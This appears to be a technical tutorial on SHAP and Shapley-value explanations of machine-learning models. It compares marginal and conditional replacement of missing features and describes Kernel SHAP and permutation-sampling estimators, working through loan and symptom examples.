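For the loan applicant at (1, 1), SHAP gives 1/2 and 1/2 while integrated gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3, because the two methods use the score at different points. With (0, 0) as the reference, SHAP uses the score only at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Income has twice the weight of savings in the network, but because of the cap, the scores at these four points don't show the difference. Integrated gradients reflects the weights because it also uses the part of the path where the score is below the cap.

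### Explanations as sums

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, which they call the explanation model:

g(z′) = φ0 + φ1·z1′ + … + φM·zM′

Each z_i′ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, M is the number of features, and φ_i is the attribution of feature i. The constant φ0 is the output when all features are missing. A function h_x turns the z_i′ values back into an input that the model accepts, for example by deleting the words whose value is 0. An additive attribution method is any method whose explanation has this form.

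They place six earlier methods in the class. Three already used Shapley's formula. Shapley regression values retrain the model on every subset of the features. Shapley sampling values, from later work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, avoid retraining by filling in missing features from the training data, and they use only a sample of the possible differences. Quantitative Input Influence is a broader framework that contains almost the same sampling procedure. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass contributions backwards through a network. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every unit's reference activation set to zero. The sixth method is LIME.

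### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. For a text, LIME makes many copies with randomly chosen words removed and runs the classifier on each. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. It then uses weighted least squares to fit a linear function of which words are present, limited to K words so that a person can read the result. For an image, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words.

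The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model. Explaining a prediction with 5,000 altered copies of the input took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. For the Inception image network, it took around 10 minutes.

The LIME paper describes a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. Counting words confirms this pattern, even if LIME's estimate of each word's share is not exact.

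Ribeiro and colleagues also name two limits. Switching patches on and off cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is spread across the whole image. If the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear function will describe it well there. They suggest measuring how well the linear function fits and reporting the result to the user.

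The second limit appears even in the two-input network. Suppose LIME samples each of the four combinations of savings and income once, and halves the weight for each missing feature. The scores are 0 with neither feature and 1 with either or both. The best-fitting linear model has a constant of 4/9 and gives 1/3 to each feature, so it predicts 10/9 for an applicant with both features, whose actual score is 1. With equal weights, the constant is 1/4 and each feature gets 1/2, so the prediction is 5/4. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, so its constant and attributions need not add up to the network's score. They found weights that make the same regression return Shapley values, and based their estimation method, Kernel SHAP, on this result.

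### Three properties and Theorem 1

To choose among additive methods, Lundberg and Lee set three requirements. Local accuracy, their name for completeness, means that the explanation model must reproduce the prediction at x. If x′ is the setting of the switches for the input being explained, then

f(x) = φ0 + Σ φ_i·x_i′

Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets nothing:

x_i′ = 0 ⇒ φ_i = 0

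In most applications, every feature of the explained row is present, so this requirement has no effect.

Consistency compares two models, f and f*. Let f_x(z′) be the output of f for the switches z′, and let z′∖i be the same switches with feature i turned off. If

f*_x(z′) − f*_x(z′∖i) ≥ f_x(z′) − f_x(z′∖i) for every z′

then φ_i(f*, x) ≥ φ_i(f, x). If a lender retrains the network and income now adds at least as much to the score as before, whatever else is present, the attribution of income must not fall.

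According to their Theorem 1, only one additive method has all three properties, and its attributions are the Shapley values. This result comes from the economist Peyton Young. Shapley had characterised his value in 1953 by four axioms: the payments add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal payments, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's payment for two games combined is the sum of their payments for each. In 1985, Young replaced the last two axioms with a monotonicity condition that corresponds to consistency.

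Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a new proof, and its idea is easy to follow with two features. Let v be 0 with no features, a with the first alone, b with the second alone and c with both. The first feature adds a if it comes first and c − b if it comes second. Now take another game in which each feature alone is worth a and both together are worth a + c − b. The first feature's contributions there are again a and c − b, so by consistency it must get the same amount in both games. But in the new game the two features are interchangeable, so each gets half of the total:

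φ_1 = (a + c − b)/2

This is the Shapley value. For the loan applicant, a, b and c are all 1, and the result is 1/2.

### The missing symmetry condition

The proof relies on symmetry, the axiom that interchangeable features get equal amounts, but Theorem 1 does not include it. Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry as an assumption in their 2016 paper, then dropped it in 2017, arguing that it follows from consistency.

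Attributions can add up correctly and be consistent without treating interchangeable features equally. Consider a rule that always adds savings first and income second. It gives the applicant at (1, 1) attributions of 1 and 0, which add up correctly. The rule is also consistent because each attribution is a single marginal contribution, which cannot fall when all of the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Yet savings and income get different amounts, even though they are interchangeable here. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) refutes the theorem with a similar two-feature example and proves a corrected version that includes symmetry.

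Many other rules also satisfy the three properties as printed. The commentary with the COVID-19 example shows that any weighted average over the orders does, and traces the error to a line of the proof that holds only if the features' names don't affect the result. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018) had studied such unequal divisions in game theory in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*. They found that every efficient division that also meets a condition they call reasonableness is a mixture of certain basic ones.

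The gap doesn't change SHAP's numbers, because SHAP weights all orders equally, but it does mean that equal weighting is an assumption, and sometimes a questionable one. For example, doctors usually check for fever before they take a swab. Counting only the two orders with the swab last raises the fever's attribution from 0.07 to 0.10. The data in a loan application all arrive at once, so there is no comparable reason to prefer one order.

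The formula printed with Theorem 1 also contains an error, which Lundberg and Lee have acknowledged in an errata document. It multiplies the differences for coalitions that contain feature i by the weights for coalitions that lack it. When all features are present, the weight includes the factorial of −1, which is undefined. A programmer should therefore use the formula given earlier.

### What the theorem leaves open

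With symmetry added, the theorem gives one answer for a given value function, but it does not determine which value function to use. For example, moving the reference from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) changes the loan applicant's values from 1/2 each to 1/4 each, and both pairs are Shapley values with all the required properties. An analyst who uses a background set instead of a single reference must also decide whether the values filled in for missing features should depend on the values of the features that are present. According to Sarpong and Commey, the value function is often the most consequential choice in the method. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) proposes a new definition of SHAP scores to avoid the unsatisfactory results that critics have found.

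The theorem also does not prove that other methods are mistaken. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency, and see this as a strong reason to use SHAP. Integrated gradients, for example, violate consistency. Suppose a second network swaps the weights, so that savings count double. It gives the same scores as the first at all four corner points, so consistency requires savings to get the same attribution in both networks. Integrated gradients give savings 1/3 in the first network and 2/3 in the second. This difference is a fault only if the scores between the corner points are irrelevant, as they are for a word that is either in a text or not. Savings vary continuously, so a user may well want the weights to affect the attribution.

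### The constant term in a linear model

For a linear model with independent features, SHAP has a simple form, which Lundberg and Lee state as Corollary 1. If f(x) = Σ w_i·x_i + b, then

φ_i = w_i·(x_i − E[x_i])

where E[x_i] is the feature's average. A feature with its average value gets 0, however large its weight. One reviewer for the conference NIPS (2017) asked why the method did not simply return the original model when that model was already easy to interpret. The reason is that SHAP measures departures from the average, while a coefficient measures the effect of one more unit.

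The corollary also sets φ0 = b, which is wrong in general. With that value, φ0 and the inputs' attributions add up to f(x) − Σ w_i·E[x_i], so local accuracy holds only if the weighted averages sum to zero. The constant should be b + Σ w_i·E[x_i], the model's average output. This also fits the published version, where Lundberg and Lee define φ0 as the output with all inputs missing.

Without its cap, the loan score is x1 + 2·x2, so b is 0. Suppose savings average 0.3 and income averages 0.1. The applicant at (0.2, 0.2) then gets attributions of −0.1 for savings and 0.2 for income. Adding these to b gives 0.1, but the applicant's score is 0.6. Adding them to the average score of 0.5 gives the correct total. The attributions are correct either way, so using b makes only the starting point of the chart wrong.

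### Tests with people and digits

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does. They asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to divide the sickness score between the symptoms, and 52 to divide the profit among the three men. The most common answer in each group agreed much better with SHAP's output than with the outputs of the other methods.

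This is modest evidence. The most common answer may still come from a minority of participants, and two games cannot represent the range of models that people want explained. Participants also had to divide credit, which is what Shapley's rule does, so the task did not test whether SHAP helps anyone understand or predict a model's behaviour.

Another NIPS reviewer of the draft wrote that it was contentious to claim SHAP is a superior form of explanation, and that the cases "have been chosen to favor SHAP". The reviewer's counterexample was a unit that responds only to a good match with some pattern. When its output is zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may give some pixels positive values and others negative ones. The unit max(0, x1 − x2) behaves this way at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0). Its output is 0 at both points, yet the attributions are 1/2 and −1/2. The reviewer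 later wrote that the authors had dealt with the concerns, but the example still shows that SHAP does not always match intuition.

The other test used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Lundberg and Lee took images of an 8, used each method to choose the pixels whose removal should change the prediction to a 3, and masked 20% of the pixels. They measured the change in the log odds between the two classes over 20 random images. The methods closer to true Shapley values produced larger changes, which suggests that SHAP can find pixels that matter jointly to a prediction.

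However, the test covers one pair of digits in one small network, and the conditions differed between methods. SHAP and LIME explained the model's output, while both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the layer before it. SHAP and LIME also ran the network 50,000 times per explanation, which takes far more computation than DeepLIFT's backward pass. Masking resembles the way SHAP switches features off to define its values, so a good result for SHAP is less surprising here than it would be in a different kind of test.

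### Interactions

An additive explanation summarizes 2^d coalition values with d + 1 numbers, so it generally loses information when the effect of one feature depends on another. For the loan score at (1, 1), SHAP assigns 1/2 to savings and 1/2 to income. It assigns the same values for the product x1·x2, which could be the score of a lender who requires both. The two SHAP charts are identical, but if the applicant loses all income, the loan score stays at 1 while the product falls to 0.

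SHAP does not ignore the interaction, however. For two features, the interaction is what both add together beyond the sum of what each adds alone:

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

When two features interact, SHAP gives each feature its own effect plus half of the interaction. Interactions among larger groups are also split equally. Sarpong and Commey explain that if a value function is 1 when every member of a group is present and 0 otherwise, Shapley's axioms require the members to share the 1 equally and all other features to get 0. Every value function that is 0 when no features are present is a weighted sum of such functions, so its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

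| Example | Effect of each feature alone | Interaction | SHAP value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan score at (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Product x1·x2 at (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sickness score, both symptoms | 5 | −8 | 1 |

The loss of information is serious in the sickness example. If the fever went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5, but a doctor who sees +1 for fever and +1 for cough would expect it to fall. The equal split is a defensible way to share the total, but it doesn't reliably show how the score changes when one feature changes.

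One remedy is to report the interactions separately, which Lundberg and Lee named as a next step. Sarpong and Commey describe one method, the Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues, which assigns amounts to groups of up to k features. With k = 1, it returns the ordinary Shapley values. With k = 2, it gives the separate effects and interactions shown in the table for the two-feature examples, and the amounts still add up to the change in output. In the profit game, it gives the three men $5, $4 and $0, and it gives −$4 to the pair of the first two because their scores overlap by that amount. Sarpong and Commey think the index is mainly useful for problems where joint effects are central, such as drug combinations and protein interactions.

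Listing interactions separately makes the explanation longer. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) relates SHAP to the functional ANOVA decomposition, which splits a function into separate effects and interactions of every size. With p features, the decomposition has 2^p terms, which is over a million for 20 features. Stopping at pairs leaves 190 interactions, still too many for a chart, and the pair terms then have to include the effects of larger groups.

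An analyst who computes interactions only among the features with the largest SHAP values can miss important ones. For example, a score might be 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, each has a SHAP value of 0, even though their interaction is −2 and removing either one would raise the score to 1.

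## Choosing what stands in for a missing feature

A trained network needs a number for every input, so an analyst computing v(S) must substitute values for the missing features. The choice of values can determine whether a feature gets any credit at all.

### Four replacements

Write x_S for the values of the present features and S̄ for the set of missing ones. The simplest replacement is a single reference r, which the loan example has used so far:

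v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄)

The marginal expectation uses a background set of K data rows, b¹ to b^K. The program copies the missing features from each row in turn, runs the model and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)] ≈ (1/K) · Σ f(x_S, b^k_S̄)

Here X is a random row of data. The values for all the missing features come from the same row, so they keep their usual relation to each other but lose their relation to the features that are present. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the attributions as an average of single-reference attributions, one for each background row. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), each input gets 1/2 relative to (0, 0) and 1/4 relative to (0.5, 0). With those two rows as the background set, each input gets the average, 3/8.

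The conditional expectation fills the gaps only with values that fit the features already present:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

If the applicant's income is present and high, the savings that go into the model are those of people with high incomes.

The last option, used in Shapley regression values, is to retrain the model on each subset of features S and set v(S) = f_S(x_S), where f_S is the model trained on S alone. This avoids making up values for the missing features, but ten features require 1,024 models, and only one of them is the model being explained.

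Many authors call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of input space where real data lie.

### SHAP's definition and its computation

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional expectation but assume that the features are independent when computing them. Under that assumption, the present features carry no information about the missing ones, so the conditional expectation equals the marginal one. When the features are correlated, Kernel SHAP's results therefore don't match the definition. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) list the same mismatch for the earlier sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

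Lundberg and Lee also offer a shortcut for linear models, which replaces the background set with one row of averages. It can fail badly for nonlinear models. Suppose half of all loan applicants are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The average row, (0.5, 0.5), has a score of 1, the same as an applicant at (1, 1), so both of that applicant's inputs get 0. With the actual applicants as the background set, the average score is 0.5 and each input gets 1/4.

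### Credit for an input the model ignores

A model with two inputs shows how much the marginal and conditional versions can differ. The model returns x1 and ignores x2. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the two features' SHAP values must sum to 1.

For two such features, the expected value of one given the other is the correlation times the known value, so if x2 = 1, the expected x1 is 0.8.

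| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives the conditional attributions:

φ1 = ½ · [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6

φ2 = ½ · [(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4

The same calculation with the marginal column gives 1 and 0. So conditional SHAP assigns 40% of the prediction to an input that does not affect the model's output.

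At the input (0, 1), the prediction is 0, exactly average, and marginal SHAP gives (0, 0). Conditional SHAP gives (−0.4, 0.4), because an observer who sees x2 = 1 expects a high prediction and then lowers that expectation on seeing x1 = 0. Conditional attributions measure what an observer learns about the prediction from each value, while marginal attributions measure how the prediction changes when someone overwrites the inputs.

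### The case for marginal replacement

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the conditional version is a conceptual mistake. It distinguishes a feature of a person or object from the number that someone enters into the program. Savings and income may influence each other in the world, but the program receives only two numbers, and those numbers cause its output. Setting one number leaves the other unchanged. The expected output under this intervention is the marginal expectation, and computing it requires no knowledge of how savings and income are related. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have defined their values with the marginal expectation, which they used only as an approximation.

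Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the dummy axiom, which requires a score of 0 for any feature the model does not use. Shapley's rule guarantees this only for features that never change v, and in the table above x2 does change the conditional v. In their test on real data, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten measurements, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor who saw such scores might conclude that a lender's model uses a forbidden feature when it does not.

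Another objection is that conditional attributions depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a column that duplicates another. In the "1 OR 1" example, with all four combinations equally likely, each value gets 1/8. If the analyst adds a copy of the second value, which the model ignores, all three columns get 1/12. The first value loses a third of its credit although neither the model nor the input has changed. Marginal attributions still give the two original values 1/8 each, and give the copy 0.

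The conditional distribution is also hard to estimate, because each coalition needs a separate one. The obvious method is to average the model's output over the data rows that match x on the present features. With continuous data, the only matching row may be x itself. In the correlated example, the coalitions containing only x1 or only x2 would then both have the value 1, and each feature would get 1/2 regardless of the correlation.

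*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) offers better estimates of the conditional distribution. One method assumes the features are normally distributed and uses the formula for the conditional mean and spread. Another weights each training row by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is its distance from x on the present features. This estimate is noisy when σ is small, because it depends on a few close rows, and approaches the marginal version as σ grows. Both methods add a model of the data to the model being explained, and errors in the data model affect the explanation.

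### Queries on combinations that never occur

Marginal replacement has the opposite problem, since it runs the model on rows unlike any in the data. In the correlated example, about one in six marginal queries with x1 = 1 has an x2 of −1 or less, compared with about one in 740 real rows with x1 = 1. Sometimes the combination is logically impossible. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a data set whose third column is the product of the first two. Replacing that column alone almost always produces a row that breaks this rule, and the model was trained on no such rows.

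This does no harm when the model ignores x2, but a small change to the model makes it serious:

g(x) = x1 + 10 · max(0, x1 − x2 − 2)

The extra term is nonzero for only about one real row in 1,300, so g and the original model almost always give the same output on real data. But the marginal attributions at (1, 1) change from (1, 0) to about (1.41, −0.42), because many of the artificial rows fall where the extra term is large. The conditional attributions stay at about (0.6, 0.4).

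Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often such rows spoil an explanation. They generated 10,000 rows in which 20 features were normally noisy copies of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five features copied the opposite value. A detector found all of these outliers, so a correct explanation should give the five largest attributions to those five features. Marginal SHAP failed to do this in about a quarter of cases when the noise was lowest and two thirds when it was highest, because mixing values from different rows itself produced outliers. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors, but Frye and colleagues computed it from the known distributions, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.

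Another objection to marginal SHAP is that it can give different explanations for models that behave identically on all real data. If the features x1 and x2 are always equal in real data, a model that returns x1 and a model that returns x2 always give the same output on that data. At (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, while conditional SHAP gives (1/2, 1/2) for both. Whether this counts against marginal SHAP depends on the user. For example, an engineer who worries that one of two sensors may fail needs to know which one the model uses.

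Simulations have not settled the dispute, because each side has measured error against its own definition. Aas and colleagues took the conditional values as the truth and found that, for a linear model, all their methods were more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues took the marginal values as the truth, which for a linear model are each weight times the feature's distance from its average, and found that the marginal version was more accurate. These studies test only how accurately a program computes a chosen quantity.

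### Matching the replacement to the purpose

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and advise against Shapley explanations outside narrow settings. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that each version is useful for its own purpose. This seems the better view, although both versions still have their drawbacks.

As their example of explaining a model, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub website to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is expected because the marginal attribution in such a model is exactly the change in log odds from setting a feature to its average. The result still illustrates that changing a feature the model ignores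 cannot help an applicant.

To study attributions used for learning about the world, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and so tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped.

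However, Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features, did about as well with marginal attributions as the other model did with conditional ones. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who wants to learn about genes may do better to change the model than the attribution method.

Retraining also suits this purpose. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, such as the use of other drugs, and then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The average attributions from retraining agreed with the conditional attributions for the original forest. When a model predicts well, both methods show how informative each feature is about the outcome.

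An audit for discrimination may need both marginal and conditional attributions. A marginal attribution of zero for a protected attribute suggests that the model does not use that column directly, but the model may still use other columns that stand in for it. Conditional attributions can reveal that these columns are related to the protected attribute. In a mortality model that Chen and colleagues trained without body mass index, the index still received conditional credit because it correlated with the other features. They add that a plain correlation analysis can also find stand-ins. Kumar and colleagues warn that a developer can make a discriminatory model look fair by controlling its behaviour on the unrealistic rows that marginal methods use, so a low marginal attribution for a protected attribute is weak evidence of fairness if the developer had a reason to hide discrimination.

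Neither version shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats such changes as a separate option, which requires knowing how the features cause one another. If x2 causes x1 in the correlated example, setting x2 to 1 raises x1 to 0.8 on average, and the attributions are (0.6, 0.4). If x1 causes x2, or something else causes both, setting x2 doesn't change x1, and the attributions are (1, 0). *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also finds that the values equal the marginal ones when a common cause explains the correlation.

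### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not produced a replacement that suits every purpose. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) argues that both versions can mislead for text. A classifier labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative, and Lu's reference ranking puts "plot" second among the words that support this label. The classifier gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but replacing "plot" with "practice" raised the probability to 51%. This makes "plot" look like evidence against the label, because "practice" itself influenced the prediction.

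Lu proposes replacements that keep each label's probability at its usual level. This makes sense for words, which have no natural zero. But the reference ranking came from a test of rankings that language researchers had suggested, so the example is a good illustration of the problem but weaker evidence that the ranking is right.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends marginal values for sparse models, which use few features, and conditional values for models with highly correlated inputs. The gene experiment is a reason for caution about choosing by model type. Its Lasso model was sparse, but the conditional values were more useful because the aim was to find genes. *cc-Shapley* (2026), part of the causal line of work, states in its subtitle that measuring feature importance "needs causal context".

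### Picking the background rows

For a marginal explanation, the background set determines what the prediction is compared with. Suppose the lender approves only applicants who score 1, so it turns down the applicant at (0.2, 0.2), who scores 0.6.

| Compared with | Reference score | Savings | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing, (0, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Approved applicant A, (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
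| Approved applicant B, (0.6, 0.2) | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| A and B together | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Only the comparisons with approved applicants help explain the refusal. Averaging them hides that either more income or more savings would have been enough, so it helps to look at some of them individually first.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches the applicant on features the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get attributions of 0, so the explanation covers only features the applicant could change.

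For a classifier, the background should reflect the comparison the user has in mind. Rows from the whole dataset help explain why a case differs from the average, while rows from class B help explain why the model predicted A rather than B. If a class makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 rows has a 37% chance of containing none of it. Sampling each class separately and weighting the rows by the true class frequencies avoids this.

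A regressor predicts a quantity, so the natural background is the population the user would compare the case with. In a model of house prices, the city may get a large attribution if the background is national. If the background contains only houses from the same city, the city's attribution is 0, and the chart shows what distinguishes the house from others in that city.

### How many rows

More rows reduce sampling noise but require more computation, because the program runs the model once per row for every coalition. In the correlated example, the marginal attribution of x1 is 1 minus the background's average x1. With K rows, its standard error is 1/√K, which is 0.1 for 100 rows and about 0.03 for 1,000. Aas and colleagues used 1,000 training rows per coalition to compare methods on equal terms, not as a recommended minimum.

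The right number of background examples depends on how much the model's output varies and how small a difference the user cares about. One can check this by computing the attributions with two separate random samples of the same size. If an important feature's attribution changes sign or rank between them, the samples are too small. This check cannot detect a poor choice of population, since two large samples from the wrong population will give similar attributions.

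### Showing the reader the dependence

A chart's caption should state the comparison, for example "compared with 500 approved applicants, average score 1". If another comparison would be equally reasonable, the analyst can print both sets of attributions side by side, as in the table of loan applicants. Inspecting a few of the artificial rows also helps. If one describes a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, the marginal chart may depend on predictions the model was never trained to make.

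Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent. For strongly correlated features, the analyst can compute both versions and report where they differ. Aas and colleagues suggest the simpler option of summing the attributions of features that depend on each other and showing one bar for the group. In the correlated example, the bar for x1 and x2 together has length 1 under either version.

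## Estimating SHAP values for a neural network

Once the analyst has chosen the references, every coalition S has a definite value v(S), but there are usually too many coalitions to compute every value. A model with 30 features has 2^30 coalitions, or about 1.07 billion. Kernel SHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually evaluates 2M + 2,048 coalitions for M features. For 30 features, this is 2,108, or about two in a million. Each coalition takes one model run per background row, so with 100 rows the program runs the network 210,800 times to explain one prediction.

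### Why exact values are hard to compute

SHAP values are faster to compute for some models. The SHAP values of a linear model follow directly from its weights, and fast exact algorithms exist for decision trees. For the maximum of M inputs, Lundberg and Lee found a method that takes about M² steps instead of M·2^M.

No such shortcut is likely for networks in general. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that even estimating Shapley values to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard. No algorithm can therefore do this for every model in time polynomial in the number of features unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect.

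Even a rough estimate of a neural network's Shapley values can be hard to compute. A small network can check whether a given setting of on/off switches satisfies a logical formula, but determining whether some setting does is a classic NP-hard problem. Suppose the network has one extra feature and outputs 1 only if that feature is present and the switches satisfy the formula. The extra feature's Shapley value is then positive if at least one setting works and 0 if none does, so an estimate within 50% of the true value would solve the NP-hard problem.

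The positive value in this argument may be as small as a billionth, which is too small to matter to anyone reading a bar chart. If an error of, say, 0.01 is acceptable on a score between 0 and 1, random sampling is enough. Vidal and Ferry also caution that NP-hardness does not make a problem intractable in practice.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP fits a linear function to the model's outputs on altered inputs, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The program works in four steps:

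1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. For each coalition, fill in the missing features from each background row.
3. Run the model on these rows and average the outputs to get v(S).
4. Fit φ0 + Σ φ_i·z_i to the results by weighted least squares, where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise. The program fixes φ0 at v(∅) and requires the attributions to add up to the prediction minus v(∅).

The weight of a coalition depends only on its size:

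π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

Here C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. With four features, a coalition of one feature has weight 3/(4·1·3) = 0.25, a coalition of two has 0.125, and a coalition of three has 0.25. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions. Their weight is infinite, so the fit must match them exactly, and the program treats them as constraints.

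According to Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 2, this regression gives the Shapley values if it includes all coalitions, uses squared error and does not penalize the coefficients. While writing the paper, they found that econometricians had published an equivalent result in 1988.

The sickness score is small enough to solve by hand. It is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, so the constraint is φ1 + φ2 = 2. Each one-symptom coalition has the weight 1/(2·1·1) = 0.5, and the program minimises

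0.5·(5 − φ1)² + 0.5·(5 − φ2)²

Substituting φ2 = 2 − φ1 and setting the derivative to zero gives −(5 − φ1) + (3 + φ1) = 0, so φ1 = 1 and φ2 = 1. Averaging over orders gave the same values. The fitted function predicts a score of 1 for a fever alone, when the true score is 5, yet the attributions are exact. A bad fit can therefore indicate interactions between features rather than wrong SHAP values.

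With 30 features, the program has to sample coalitions. The original method draws each coalition with a probability proportional to its weight, then counts all draws equally in the regression. About 26% of the draws fall on the 60 coalitions with one feature present or one missing. To avoid drawing them repeatedly, the SHAP library evaluates every coalition of a given size once when the budget allows. It also uses paired sampling, which adds the complement of each coalition it draws, so each feature is present in exactly half of the sample. In Musco and Witter's tests of their own estimator, pairing cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more.

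Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with an older sampling method on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its inputs and the other only 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs for the same accuracy, especially with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. The penalty suits a tree that ignores 97 inputs, but in a network that relies slightly on each of hundreds of inputs, it can erase real attributions. Their Theorem 2 also assumes there is no penalty.

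### Permutation sampling

The main alternative follows Shapley's rule directly. The program draws a random order of the features, starts from the reference, switches the features on one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. A feature's estimated SHAP value is its average change over many orders. Each order of M features requires M − 1 new coalitions, because all orders share the empty and the full one, so a limit of 2,108 coalitions allows 72 orders of 30 features.

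For the loan applicant at (1, 1), each order gives the whole point to whichever input comes first. The estimated attribution for savings is therefore an average of zeros and ones, with a standard error of 0.5/√n after n random orders, or about 0.06 after 72. Running each order forwards and backwards removes this error, because savings come first in one direction and income in the other. It also removes the error for any model whose interactions involve at most two features.

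Permutation sampling is simple, but each model output helps to estimate at most two attributions, those of the feature just added and the feature added next. In Kernel SHAP's regression, every output affects all the estimates.

Sampling may save little computation when there are few features. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) estimates how much each passage of text contributes to a language model's answer, using 50 random orders for about ten passages. This requires evaluating about 450 coalitions, compared with 1,024 for an exact calculation.

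### Reporting the sampling error

Neither Kernel SHAP nor permutation sampling has a built-in check for poor estimates. Kernel SHAP forces the attributions to add up to the right total, and in permutation sampling the changes along any order add up to it, so the sum is correct even if every attribution is far off. With integrated gradients, a gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output means that the program used too few points.

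The analyst should repeat the SHAP calculation, for example with ten random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation of each attribution. If income gets 0.30, savings get 0.27 and both vary by 0.05 between seeds, the analyst can't tell from the chart which matters more. Fixing the seed makes the chart reproducible but doesn't reduce the error. Halving the error takes about four times as many coalitions.

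Keeping the background rows fixed during this test means that the variation comes only from the choice of coalitions. The R function *permshap* automates part of this work by sampling until the values are precise enough and returning standard errors.

### Methods that use the network's layers

Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling treat the network as a black box. Other methods use its weights and finish in one or a few backward passes, but they compute something slightly different from Shapley values.

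Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network. Each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. At (0.2, 0.2), the sum in the loan network's unit is 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4. The network subtracts this from 1, so the unit receives −0.4. Savings contributed −0.2 to the sum and get −0.4 · (−0.2/0.4) = 0.2, and income gets 0.4. At (1, 1), the unit outputs 0, so both inputs get 0 and the constant 1 in the output accounts for the whole score.

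Gradient times input gives the same numbers. According to Sarpong and Commey, the basic form of relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient times input for any network of such units without constant terms.

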